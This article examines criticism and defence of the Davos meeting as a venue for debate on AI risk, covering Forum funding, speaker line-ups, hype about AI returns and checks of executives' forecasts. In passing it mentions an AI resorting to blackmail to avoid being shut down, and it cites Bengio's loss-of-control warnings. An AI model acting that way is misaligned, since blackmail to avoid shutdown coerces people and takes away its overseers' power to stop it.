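# Criticism and defence of Davos as a venue for debate on AI risk

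## How the Davos meeting works and how AI came to dominate it

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a Swiss non-profit foundation that brings politicians, company heads, academics and campaigners together each January in Davos, a ski town in the Alps. The name "Davos" is also used for the meeting, and usually includes the many unofficial events that companies and countries hold there that week. In recent years the heads of the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have used the week to tell governments, investors and journalists what they expect AI to do and how dangerous they think it could be. The dangers range from lost jobs to AI systems that nobody can control. People disagree about whether Davos is a good place for that conversation, and much of the disagreement is about who pays for the meeting, who gets in and who picks the subjects.

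### A foundation without a mandate

Klaus Schwab, a professor of business policy at the University of Geneva, founded the organisation in 1971 as the European Management Forum. Its first meetings had the European Commission's patronage and dealt mainly with how European companies could catch up with American management, according to *Discreet Power*, a book by the Swedish researchers Garsten and Sörbom that draws on four years of on-and-off fieldwork around the Forum. The Forum soon gave up the Commission's patronage and turned to global questions.

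In a 1971 book on managing engineering firms, Schwab argued that a company succeeds when its managers take account of everyone with a stake in it, including employees, trade unions, local communities and government as well as shareholders and customers. He extended this idea to world politics in the multistakeholder model, in which companies, governments and civil society (such as charities, unions and religious bodies) are meant to work as partners to solve global problems.

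Supporters of the model point out that many problems cross borders, but only states can join the United Nations, so the companies that hold much of the money and know-how have no seat there. The head of an association of some two hundred companies told Garsten and Sörbom over lunch in Davos in 2011, "Nobody is in charge of global problems." The argument fits AI fairly well because private companies build the strongest systems.

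The Forum's weak point is its lack of authority. Schwab said, "We were not mandated by anybody", and the Forum can neither pass laws nor bind anyone who attends. Defenders cite this to answer the suspicion that it governs. The association head called it a distributor of ideas and no place for decisions, but immediately added that it gives its strategic partners, the top tier of corporate funders, a place to pursue issues and make decisions. Garsten and Sörbom base their criticism on the second claim. They call the Forum's approach discretionary governance, meaning that the organisation and its members exercise influence at their own judgement, beyond democratic control, by drawing others into political issues that the Forum has defined. They visited Davos from 2011 to 2013, before AI mattered much there, so their evidence concerns how the meeting works and does not show how anyone uses it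 where AI is concerned.

Companies provide most of the World Economic Forum's funding. Garsten and Sörbom say that it comes exclusively from large transnational corporations, but that is slightly too strong for the present. The notes to the Forum's *Financial statements* for the year to June 2026 cover donations from institutions and individuals as well as income from memberships, partnerships and registrations. Internal teams vet partners and members for suitability. Management rates the Forum's exposure to market risk as low because its revenues are diverse. This presumably means that the money comes from many payers, which would make it hard for any single AI company to buy control of the programme. It does not address the broader complaint that business as a whole funds the Forum.

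People from business also hold most of the seats on the Forum's board of trustees. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) lists 28 trustees, fifteen of whom hold posts in companies or investment firms (sixteen counting Al Gore, the former US vice-president, who chairs an investment firm). Two come from BlackRock, the asset manager. No trustee runs a frontier AI laboratory, though Marc Benioff's Salesforce and Julie Sweet's Accenture both sell AI products or services. The trustees from outside business include a physicist, a cellist, a queen and the heads of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization.

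The Forum's leadership has been unsettled since Schwab stepped down in April 2025, though none of the departures had to do with AI. Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, the former Nestlé chairman who stood in as chair, left after falling out with Schwab, Swissinfo reported that October. Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chair of the drug company Roche, became interim co-chairs in August. By then the trustees had cleared Schwab after an investigation by the Forum, according to The National's *BlackRock's Fink appointed as interim co-chairman of World Economic Forum* (2025). Six months later Børge Brende resigned as president and chief executive, following an inquiry into his links with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Fink and Hoffmann said the inquiry had found no concerns beyond those already disclosed, and they replaced him with Alois Zwinggi. The post is mainly operational,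 according to Swissinfo's *WEF Chief Executive Brende Steps Down Amid Epstein Links*, while the chair is the Forum's public face.

### Two meetings in one week

The Forum organises the official programme, which takes place mostly in the Davos Congress Centre, and nobody attends without an invitation. When the researchers Garsten and Sörbom arrived without one in 2011, guards with automatic weapons stood at the gates. After some pleading, one guard let them through to a pizzeria where they had a lunch appointment, and watched them until they went in. Journalists had to apply months ahead, and the Forum admitted only those it trusted.

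In *Davos 2026*, the World Economic Forum's own preview of the January 2026 meeting, Markovitz and Di Caro announced close to 3,000 participants from over 130 countries, including around 1,700 business leaders. The final tally in the Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* includes 64 heads of state and government, 830 chief executives, 12 Nobel laureates and about 80 unicorns (private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars) and technology pioneers. The heads of Oxfam and the International Trade Union Confederation were also on the guest list, but civil society had few representatives compared with business. Garsten and Sörbom also estimate three thousand participants for the 2017 meeting, so AI has gained its place at Davos while the meeting has stayed roughly the same size.

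Forum staff set the sessions and choose who speaks, and the management includes a head of event editorial. The Forum calls the result an impartial platform. The World Economic Forum's closing release, *Annual Meeting 2026* (2026), gives a total of some 200 sessions and workshops, while Markovitz and Di Caro had promised live broadcasts of more than 200. The two counts do not quite match, but either way anyone with an internet connection can watch a large part of the official programme and use the recordings to check what speakers said about AI. The recordings do not cover the talk in corridors, hotel suites and restaurants, which the week is famous for, according to the consultancy page McKinsey's *What is Davos?*

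A small part of the annual meeting is open to the public. Anybody can register for the Open Forum, a series of sessions that the World Economic Forum also streams. The headline topics in the World Economic Forum's *Open Forum Davos 2026* (2026) included the space race, quantum physics, food, medicine and the future of mountain regions. AI was not among them, even though it filled much of the week elsewhere.

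The Forum does not host the events outside the fence. Companies, countries and non-profits hire shops, cafés and hotel rooms for the week, many of them on the Promenade, the town's main street, and put their names on the front. Each of these spaces is called a House. The sponsor sets the programme, picks the speakers and decides who comes in, so access varies from one House to another. Independent events in hotels work in much the same way. For instance, the magazine Newsweek will hold its *Global Food Systems Forum 2027*, a half-day meeting, at a Promenade hotel on 20 January 2027. It has its own registration page and an agenda that ranges from crop science to artificial intelligence. The organisers say it takes place "alongside" the Forum's meeting, and the Forum does not run it.

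Critics often blame one of these meetings for what happens at the other. A slogan in a shop window reflects on the company that rented the shop, whereas a panel with four chief executives and no outside researcher would reflect on the Forum, whose staff put the panel together. But the two meetings are connected. Sponsors rent on the Promenade because the Forum has brought 3,000 powerful people within walking distance. A participant from a Scandinavian corporate foundation told Garsten and Sörbom, "If you are not here, you do not exist." Many of the 3,000 spend the day going back and forth between the two meetings.

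### From the Fourth Industrial Revolution to the Intelligent Age

AI first came to Davos as part of the January 2016 meeting's broader theme, "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution". The Fourth Industrial Revolution was Schwab's term for the merging of digital, physical and biological technologies, including AI, robotics, gene editing and 3D printing. In his invitation to the 2017 meeting, which Garsten and Sörbom quote, Schwab named it alongside security as one of the world's challenges and asked for "responsive and responsible leadership" to meet them. This established how the Forum still talks about technology, as a change that is coming in any case and that leaders have to manage.

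In January 2018 several prominent speakers took a darker view. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in a talk called "Will the Future Be Human?", warned that those who control data could gain control over people. Theresa May, then the British prime minister, devoted much of a speech to AI and said that the United Kingdom would join a new Forum council on the subject. The investor George Soros attacked Facebook and Google as monopolies and feared an alliance between such companies and authoritarian states. Harari spoke on the official stage and Soros at a private dinner, but press reports attributed both sets of remarks to "Davos". Their warnings were mostly about power over data, and the idea that an AI system might escape human control was still marginal at Davos.

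OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, seven weeks before the 2023 meeting, and AI quickly went from a strand of the programme to one of its main subjects. The official programme for January 2024 had more than two dozen sessions on AI. The 2025 theme was "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age", which led to discussion of AI, digitalisation and the energy transition, according to Business Chief's *What Can Leaders Expect from the WEF's Davos 2026 Meeting?* By October 2025 the Forum's 37 expert councils were also adapting their work to "Intelligent Age technologies", according to the annual report.

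The theme for 2026, "A Spirit of Dialogue", did not mention technology, yet the Forum listed the heads of Nvidia, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its expected guests. Fink, who is one of the Forum's two chairs and runs the world's largest asset manager, interviewed Elon Musk, one of the world's largest AI investors, on stage about AI, robots, space and energy. *Live from Davos 2026*, the Forum's live blog, covered the conversation (Markovitz, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026). That week the Forum also published a report on how leading organisations make AI work and announced five more of its Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

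AI clearly led among the technologies on the 2026 programme, but "dominate" is still a strong word for its place in the meeting as a whole, which it shared with a crisis in relations between states. Donald Trump attended, one of six G7 leaders announced in the preview, and the annual report's account of the week opens with geopolitics and rebuilding trust. AI comes after that, paired with economic change as a source of growth and risk. The risks the report describes are those of investing too little in skills, resilience and inclusive systems. Media coverage and views of the live sessions doubled compared with 2025, but the increase can't be attributed to AI because Trump's presence could also explain it.

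The next meeting runs from 18 to 22 January 2027. The resort's listing on Davos.ch, *World Economic Forum Annual Meeting 2027*, gives an expected attendance of about 3,000, which is the usual size. McKinsey gives the theme as "Deliberate Conversations on the Future", with five topics: people, technology, growth, planet and geoeconomics. These nearly match the headings the Forum used for its work the previous year, and none is devoted to AI.

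Fink and Hoffmann will still be in charge. On 4 December 2026 the trustees voted unanimously to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank and a fellow trustee. She leaves the bank on 7 February and takes over at the Forum in the second half of March, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026). She may not stay long, because she is reportedly also interested in the French presidency, which voters will fill in the spring. Hotz (2026), in *EZB-Präsidentin Christine Lagarde ist neue WEF-Chefin*, points out that if she won, the Forum would be looking for a new chair within about two months. Any changes she might make to the Forum's handling of AI, or to the weight of business on the programme, could show at the 2028 meeting at the earliest.

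### The claims in dispute

Critics of Davos as a place to debate AI risk say that its speakers and sponsors hype AI beyond what the evidence supports. They also say that the meeting frames risk as company heads and governments see it, and gives little room to people who neither work for nor depend financially on a company that builds or sells AI. Their third criticism is that the Forum makes the views of interested companies look like the advice of a neutral body. Defenders answer that Davos usefully connects rival laboratories with one another and with the governments that may have to regulate them.

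## Storefronts, sales talk and the charge of hype

People who complain that Davos sells AI can mean different things. Some dislike the advertising that fills the Promenade, and some think AI crowds out subjects such as climate change and poverty. Others say that companies' claims about AI are false or unproven. Only this last complaint is about hype, because hype depends on whether a claim is true and supported, not on where or how prominently it is made.

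### What fills the street

AI branding took over the Promenade in January 2024, displacing cryptocurrency firms that had previously had a large presence there, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Miami (2025). A year later, Intel, Salesforce and Workday all advertised AI on their storefronts. *AI Davos* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes AI and Big Tech Houses lining the street in January 2026.

The best-known number for 2026 comes from Business Insider's *What techies really talked about at Davos*, in which one attendee estimated that 80% of the Houses were tech. This is an impression from walking down the street, and "tech" is broader than AI. Meta, one of the two most visible companies, drew people in with free hot chocolate. Space on the street also does not reflect importance in AI very well, since Google was away from the main action and OpenAI had no House.

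In 2016, renting a store for the week cost between $25,000 and $500,000, and the tenant also paid to clear it out, redesign it and put everything back (Fortune, 2016). Ten years later, the rent for a pavilion was often above $1 million, according to the AI-generated digest published with Caixin Global's *A Walk Down the Davos Promenade Reveals a New World Order* (2026). The two figures may cover different kinds of space, so they are only a rough guide to how far prices have risen. By comparison, executives spend at most $1 million a year on access, according to *Inside Davos' pricey power club* (Lake, 2026). Sponsors can also share the cost of a venue, and Microsoft and McKinsey reportedly put $1 million each into the USA House, according to Big Technology's *Davos Dispatch*.

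The town has started to restrict building and advertising for the meeting. It approved 132 medium-sized and large building projects for 2026, about 10% more than the year before, according to *Davos WEF 2027* (2026), a briefing from Native Spaces, an agency that rents out venues there. In June 2026 Corriere del Ticino's *Davos* (2026) reported 35 fines over temporary structures, one of which reached 50,000 francs. For 2027 the municipality approved 125 projects and turned down 21 under a new quota, as Swissinfo's *Davos rejects 21 temporary construction projects for WEF* (2026) reports. It also stopped companies from getting round the limit of ten square metres of digital advertising per project by placing screens a metre and a half behind the shop window. But the quota doesn't cover projects that are purely advertising or distinguish between an AI company and a national pavilion, so AI may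 be just as prominent on the street in January 2027 even if there is slightly less construction.

Defenders can fairly say that a shopfront is at least open about its source, since nobody mistakes a Cisco sign for neutral advice. This defence is weaker for what happens inside. The newsletter Big Technology arranged with the chip company Qualcomm to record live podcasts in Qualcomm's House, and told readers so in advance. Its writer, Kantrowitz, then reported that Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, thinks AI devices could become a bigger market than smartphones and expects ten billion of them. A reader who later sees that number in another writer's article is unlikely to know about the arrangement.

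The new quota could also make companies' sales pitches harder to see. Native Spaces, which has venues to fill, advises companies without a permit to use hotels, chalets and private dinners, and recommends the dinners as discreet. The advice is self-interested, but companies that follow it will pitch where passers-by cannot tell who is paying.

### Does AI crowd out everything else?

There is less evidence that AI displaces other subjects. On the first day of the 2026 meeting, the newsletter *Davos Daily* remarked in passing that climate change had lost emphasis that year. The Daily Beast (2026) reported that attendees missed the old focus on cooperation on global challenges, and that some compared the week to SXSW, the tech and film festival in Austin. The same attendees were just as unhappy about the pageantry around Donald Trump.

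The main difficulty for this complaint is that Trump's visit drew attention away from AI too. Kahn and Zillman (2026) wrote in *Last year, AI hype wowed Davos* that his arrival eclipsed nearly every other discussion, though people who were not talking about Trump were talking about AI. According to Fortune (2026), coverage of Trump's speech overshadowed an on-stage forecast of heavy job losses by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

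A proper test would require counting sessions by subject over several years. If the January 2024 programme was about as large as the 2026 one, roughly one in eight of its sessions was about AI, which left most of the programme for other subjects.

Such a count would miss a subtler kind of displacement. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, talked about energy at Davos in 2026, but the problem he described was a shortage of power for AI. Quartz reported that Amazon was investing in small nuclear reactors to help relieve it. A session like that would count as an energy session even if nobody mentioned the climate. Critics who care about climate change can reasonably object to those priorities, though everything Jassy said about the shortage could be true.

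### The year of returns

Much of the sales talk in January 2026 was about return on investment (ROI), meaning whether companies that buy AI get their money back. Andrew, writing for the AI governance non-profit Fathom (2026), noted billboards reading "The Future is AI" and "We Help Determine Your ROI on AI". Cisco and IBM went further, with slogans guaranteeing that they had found the formula for returns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Davos Crowd Focuses on AI Returns After Year of Heavy Investment* (2026).

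A guarantee of returns can be checked, unlike "The Future is AI", which is too vague to be false, and the evidence for returns that week was poor. Kahn and Zillman cite research by the accounting and consulting firm PwC in which more than half of companies said they were getting "nothing" out of AI. Andrew also describes a panel at which an audience member asked the head of a major consulting firm for one strong case of a business that had adopted AI and seen clear returns. The panelist hesitated and changed the subject.

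That anecdote has been popular with critics, but it deserves limited weight. Andrew names neither the person nor the firm, and a speaker who goes blank on stage does not prove that there are no good cases. Kahn and Zillman heard some at a side event, where a co-founder of Automation Anywhere described customers that had improved their data or moved workers to new tasks. The co-head of another software company, Celonis, told Kahn that businesses with a dedicated centre for the work got eight times the return of those without one. Both companies sell the kind of software they were praising. PwC's chairman blamed the poor results on neglected basics such as clean data and governance, but PwC has an interest too, because consultants help with those basics. The evidence supports the claim that some buyers profit from AI and that many had not yet done so. A slogan that guarantees returns goes well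 beyond that evidence, which makes it hype in the strict sense.

Defenders reply that the 2026 meeting was more sober than earlier ones, and several observers agree. Kahn and Zillman found business leaders less wowed by hype and more concerned with making the technology work at scale. Bloomberg Law contrasted the previous year's calls for massive investment with a new interest in proving the payoff. James Landay, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, recalled people saying in earlier years that any company slow to adopt AI would be "toast". In Stanford HAI's *What Davos Said About AI This Year* (2026), he said that leaders now wanted actual returns but that "the hype is still there".

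Fortune's newsletter published contrasting views. The day after Kahn and Zillman's piece, it ran Shontell (2026), *CEOs at Davos are buying into the agentic AI hype*, about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Talk of returns is also an ambiguous sign of sobriety, because buyers who ask for proof and sellers who promise it use the same words. Rasmus Rothe of Merantix, a co-host of the AI House, declared 2026 the "year of AI ROI".

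The defence has better evidence in the public doubts of people with money at stake. Kantrowitz reported that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said AI "probably is a bubble", and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought parts of the industry were in one. At the AI House, which tech companies help to pay for, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun argued that large language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT, would never reach human-level intelligence. Kahn (2026) explains in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that LeCun had just founded a company to build an alternative. His talk was therefore also a sales pitch, though it was directed against most of the other companies on the street.

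### Amodei's forecasts, eleven months on

Amodei's forecasts at Davos were specific enough to check, unlike most talk there, because they had deadlines. Kahn reports that Amodei told an audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields within two, and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. The software forecast also advertises Anthropic's products, since the company sells models that write code.

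Amodei's own words were more careful. He said that models might be six to twelve months away from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from end to end, according to UWCISA's (2026) account of the session. Fortune and The Decoder's *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs and internships* (2026) both reported that the jobs forecast covered only entry-level white-collar work and gave a range of one to five years. Kahn's version covers all white-collar workers, which is a far bigger claim. For the research forecast, Kahn quotes only the words "Nobel-level", which leaves the standard rather vague. News reports therefore add some of the exaggeration that critics hear from Davos. The World Economic Forum publishes a transcript, but warns that speech-recognition software produced it and may have made errors.

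Whether a forecast was hype depends on the evidence at the time rather than on whether it comes true. In January, Amodei's evidence was that some Anthropic engineers had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. That is real evidence, but it came from one unusually advanced company, and the audience could not check it.

On software, the part about writing code has held up well. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. But it does not yet seem to do the rest of the job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). If models were doing the whole job, releases would probably have risen much more. The likely reason they didn't is that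 people still have to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for shipping it.

Amodei could answer that the forecast was about what models can do, while the study measured what companies had gained from them, presumably using older models. This is a fair point about "most, maybe all", and the twelve months do not end until January 2027, around the time of the next Davos meeting. But it does not defend the version in Kahn's report, because AI has not replaced the work of all software developers and will not do so in the next six weeks.

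The forecast about research looked the wildest in January but has proved the most accurate. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute is about who deserves credit, and a computer has checked the proof. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. That month OpenAI also released AI solutions to two problems in optimization. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems in her post *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

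There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but these results are at least of that standard. The forecast's claim about "multiple fields" remains open. Mathematics and theoretical computer science are closely related, and in both a proof can be checked without a laboratory. Physics, chemistry and medicine, where the Nobel committees do give prizes, depend on experiments that take time however good the reasoning is. Hassabis set a harder test at Davos, that AI come up with breakthrough conjectures of its own, but this year's famous proofs settle questions that people had posed. Amodei's forecast runs until January 2028. It has come true early for mathematics, and it is too soon to judge it for the experimental sciences.

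It is also too soon to judge the forecast about jobs, which gives a range of January 2027 to January 2031. Other chief executives at Davos doubted that AI would take jobs so fast, according to another article in Fortune (2026). But Hassabis said that entry-level jobs and internships could suffer within the year and that DeepMind was already noticing this. Landay heard a tech executive describe orders to grow a business by some $40 billion over three to five years without adding staff. If many companies do this, young people will lose out because jobs they might have taken are never advertised, and counts of layoffs will miss most of the damage. New findings from Stanford HAI's AI Index, announced in November 2026, show a more uneven picture of the labour market than researchers had seen before. Amodei himself was "changing the narrative" on white-collar work by May, according to Lichtenberg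 (2026) in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*.

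## Who speaks about AI risk and how regulation is framed

Amodei gives some of the starkest warnings about AI at Davos, and he also runs a company that sells it. Critics who want more independent safety voices at the meeting would not count him as one, because his living depends on AI. A list of speakers can show whether independent voices attend, but their influence is harder to judge because it depends on where they speak and who listens.

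### Who counts as independent

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and one of the scientists behind modern AI, is the clearest case of a speaker with a project to promote but no product to sell. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build what he calls scientist AI, which would learn to make honest predictions instead of imitating people. If an AI agent proposed an action, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm and veto the action if that chance exceeded a limit set by society. Bengio explained this at Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), a transcript and summary from Diplo, a non-profit that trains diplomats. His project benefits if people share his fears, which is a reason to check what he says, but this is a much weaker interest than having a product on the market.

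Amodei fails the test, yet he often sounds as worried as the academics. *World Economic Forum 2025 at Davos* (2025), Diplo's analysis of the previous year's meeting on Digital Watch, describes him as the most pessimistic speaker in a session with Marc Benioff and Google's Ruth Porat, because he feared that AI would strengthen authoritarian governments. His interest probably affects which remedies he chooses more than whether he mentions danger. *AI at Davos 2026* (Davies, 2026) reports him saying that not selling chips to China was one of the biggest things anyone could do to gain time. He may well be right, but the cost would fall on chip makers and on Anthropic's Chinese rivals. An independent speaker can more easily recommend something that would cost Anthropic money.

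Eric Xing is president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which builds its own large models, and he came to Davos partly to talk about them. He technically passes the test of independence because a university isn't a company, but it would be odd to treat him as an outside check on developers when he is a developer himself.

Counting speakers by employer is useful, but an employer is a poor guide to what any one speaker will say. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he spoke at the AI House in January 2024, so he counts as an industry speaker. Yet he told the audience that large language models of the usual design, which Meta was building, were "intrinsically unsafe". He also said that human-level AI was nowhere near, a more convenient message for a company facing calls for regulation.

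### The line-ups

Independent safety researchers also attend. In 2025 the Forum held a session on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Bengio warned about losing control of such systems, while Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, stressed the benefits. The Forum developed the session with the magazine The Atlantic, according to the World Economic Forum's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025).

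Bengio returned in January 2026 for a panel with Xing, Harari and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, remarked that people accept perhaps a one in ten million chance of a nuclear plant exploding, but keep building AI despite predictions of around a 10% chance that it will wipe out humanity. Choi wants AI systems to keep learning after their release, as people do, but Bengio objected that a system that keeps changing may no longer behave as it did in its safety tests. All the panellists supported making today's systems open source, so that anyone can download and alter them. Bengio thought this could become too dangerous once models were powerful enough to serve as weapons, while Xing trusted existing checks to cope.

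The AI House debate of 2024 took place outside the official programme. LeCun's main opponent was Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) known for warning that AI could end humanity. The other two panellists worked for the AI companies Cohere and Lakera. In the published takeaways, Tegmark's headline warning is about deepfakes in an election year, and Lakera's chief executive asks for less discussion of what may happen and more of "100% certain risks". Lakera (2024), which sells protection against present-day risks, wrote those takeaways, so the debate itself may have been more balanced.

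To show who does most of the talking, the table below sorts the speakers at six AI panels and two interviews in January 2026 by employer, leaving out moderators and interviewers. Most of the line-ups come from Markovitz and colleagues. The others come from Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term* (2026), from Telecom Live's *WEF 2026* (2026) for the AGI session, and from The American Vandal's *You have to use it. You have to trust it* for Fink's interview with Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft.

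| Session | Companies that build or sell AI | Other companies | Governments and international bodies | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling AI: Now Comes the Hard Part | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Power Play, No Referees | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Next Phase of Intelligence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Building AI for the Long Term | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The Day After AGI | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Panel on robots and autonomous systems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
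| Interviews with Musk and Nadella | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Fifteen of the 23 speakers in the table worked for companies, including 11 at businesses that build or sell AI or the computing power it runs on. Four of the five academics sat on the same panel. The fifth, Daniela Rus of MIT, was the only academic among the other 19 speakers, and she talked about what robots can and cannot do. None of the speakers represented a trade union, a campaign group or a public body that tests AI models for safety.

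The table covers at most about a sixth of the sessions discussing AI, which Big Technology put at 48 or more, and it favours the prominent ones. The World Economic Forum's *人工智能* (2026), its Chinese-language page on AI, also lists a town hall on the ethics of AI and a session of the public Open Forum, where the mix of speakers may have been different. Some of the sorting is also a matter of judgement, since Accenture counts as an AI seller because it sells AI services, and someone could argue for moving Philips, which makes medical equipment, into the same column. But no reasonable re-sorting would change the main result that independent academics had one good panel and company people had most of the others.

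### How much room they get

The best-known complaint about marginality after the 2026 meeting came from Andrew of Fathom, an AI governance non-profit. He saw Houses, especially one called Human Change, where people discussed children, education and the duties of developers. Participants told him these conversations were little like those on the rest of the Promenade. He wrote that the humanist and commercial events were "barely in contact" and that, if this continued, commercial incentives alone would shape AI.

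Andrew's account is about the Promenade, so it is weak evidence against the Forum. His claim that humanist questions "never reach the main stage" is also too strong. The Forum gave Bengio and Harari a panel and put Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, in a session on parenting. Haidt said there that technology companies had hacked children's attention and that AI would let them hack children's emotional attachments too. Fathom isn't a neutral observer, because it wants governments to use independent verifiers of AI and benefits from the impression that nobody is addressing the problem.

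The timetable is better evidence for Andrew's argument than his own examples are. At 8:15 on the Tuesday, the Forum began its first big AI session of the week, in which the heads of Philips, Visa, Saudi Aramco and Accenture discussed how to spread AI through a company. According to Markovitz and colleagues, a panel called "Workers in the Driver's Seat" started at the same time. Its speakers included Luc Triangle, who leads the International Trade Union Confederation. Clashes are unavoidable in so large a programme, but anyone who chose the AI session missed a union leader who could have given the workers' view.

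Reuters found that fears about AI had become a secondary concern that week. In its report, reprinted by Dawn as *‘Jobs, jobs, jobs’ the AI mantra in Davos* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang promised more work for plumbers, electricians and steelworkers. Christy Hoffman, head of UNI Global Union, replied that companies sell AI as a productivity tool, "which often means doing more with fewer workers". Before the meeting, she had argued that private companies would take the gains and leave society with the costs, according to Dludla's *UNI Global Union warns of AI-driven job losses, rising techno-authoritarianism* (2026).

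But worries about jobs did reach the main programme, raised by a speaker who does not sell AI. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said a "tsunami" was hitting the labour market. The IMF expects AI to change or eliminate 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in rich countries. Markovitz and colleagues report that when asked on another panel whether the world was ready, she said no and added that the IMF itself had gone from 200 translators to 50.

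### What the words of 2025 can tell

Diplo analysed 75 sessions on AI and digital topics at the 2025 meeting, in which 329 people spoke 516,782 words. They said "AI" 1,814 times and "risk" 275 times. A critic could cite these counts as proof that speakers at Davos discuss AI but ignore its dangers.

Diplo's count of the words "AI" and "risk" proves very little. Diplo chose sessions about AI and digital technology, so "AI" was bound to come up constantly. "Risk" is only one of many words for danger. Bengio can describe an AI that resorts to blackmail to avoid being shut down without saying "risk", and a banker can say it repeatedly about loans. A fair test would compare the same words over several years, or at Davos and another conference. Diplo's figures also need some care, because it gives the total length as 200,783 minutes, which matches its other figure of two days and nearly eight hours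 only if the unit is seconds.

Diplo's analysis of what speakers said at Davos found that in 2023 they treated ChatGPT as both a magical breakthrough and a threat to humanity. By 2025 they had largely moved on to lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and Diplo announced the "End of the 'AI Doom' Era". That was premature even for 2025, since Bengio talks about loss of control in Diplo's own summary.

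Digital Watch also noted that speakers at the 2025 sessions hardly mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap models rivalled the best American ones, or the risk that investment in AI was a bubble. Davies, however, remembers DeepSeek causing a frenzy at Davos that year. Both accounts could be right if people talked about the company in the corridors but hardly at all on stage. Diplo is a little unfair about the bubble, because it cites a trillion-dollar fall in technology shares that happened three days after the meeting closed. But speakers could have seen before the fall that the boom might end.

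A year later both subjects were on the programme, but the people discussing them had a great deal to lose if investors became alarmed. Nadella told Fink that it would be a telltale sign of a bubble if people talked only about technology firms. On the panel about building AI for the long term, executives from OpenAI, BlackRock, the Emirati AI company G42 and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, dismissed the worry. CoreWeave's chief executive said that DeepSeek's efficiency had only made his clients demand more chips.

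### Where the Forum's own survey puts AI

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI as a serious danger, though mostly a distant one. It places "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" eighth among the risks for 2026, thirtieth out of 33 over two years and fifth over ten years. The drop from eighth to thirtieth comes from a change of question. For 2026, respondents picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis, and 4% of them chose AI. For the longer periods, they scored the severity of each risk from one to seven, and the Forum averaged the scores. A small group of very worried respondents can therefore raise a risk's place in the first ranking while having little effect on its average score in the second.

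That group was about fifty people, or 4% of the 1,302 responses the World Economic Forum used. The Forum collected the responses in August and September 2025 from its own network of academics, business people, officials and campaigners. The survey therefore shows what people close to the Forum thought, and few of them are likely to be AI specialists. The Forum suggests that respondents may have seen AI as part of more immediate dangers, such as misinformation, which they ranked second among risks over the next two years.

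By autumn 2026 the danger looked less distant. In October AP-NORC published a poll titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The line-ups for January 2027 will be the first to show whether the Forum gives such fears more time.

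### Do executives set the terms?

Even if the Forum invited more academics, company heads could still define the problem. The argument that they do so relies on three claims: executives treat automation as inevitable, prefer light or voluntary rules, and say different things in private than in public.

In a January 2019 New York Times column from Davos, which ZNetwork reprinted, Kevin Roose wrote that executives there talked about automation as if it were inevitable, like a hurricane, and said that competitors would overtake them if they held back. A company that refuses to automate may indeed lose business to one that does, which is a good argument for rules that bind all of them. It doesn't settle who should get the money that automation saves, which Roose rightly called a choice.

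The American Vandal, a newsletter hostile to the AI industry, made a harsher version of the argument in 2026. It cited Nadella's remark to Fink that AI is "going to be diffused", meaning that its use will spread everywhere, and concluded that the two men planned to have employers and governments force it on people. Nadella clearly assumed that AI would spread, but the use of force is the newsletter's inference. It fits badly with his warning at the same meeting that AI has to do something useful for people and communities. Not everyone in the industry treats the speed of AI as fixed, either. Hassabis called for minimum international safety standards and a slightly slower pace.

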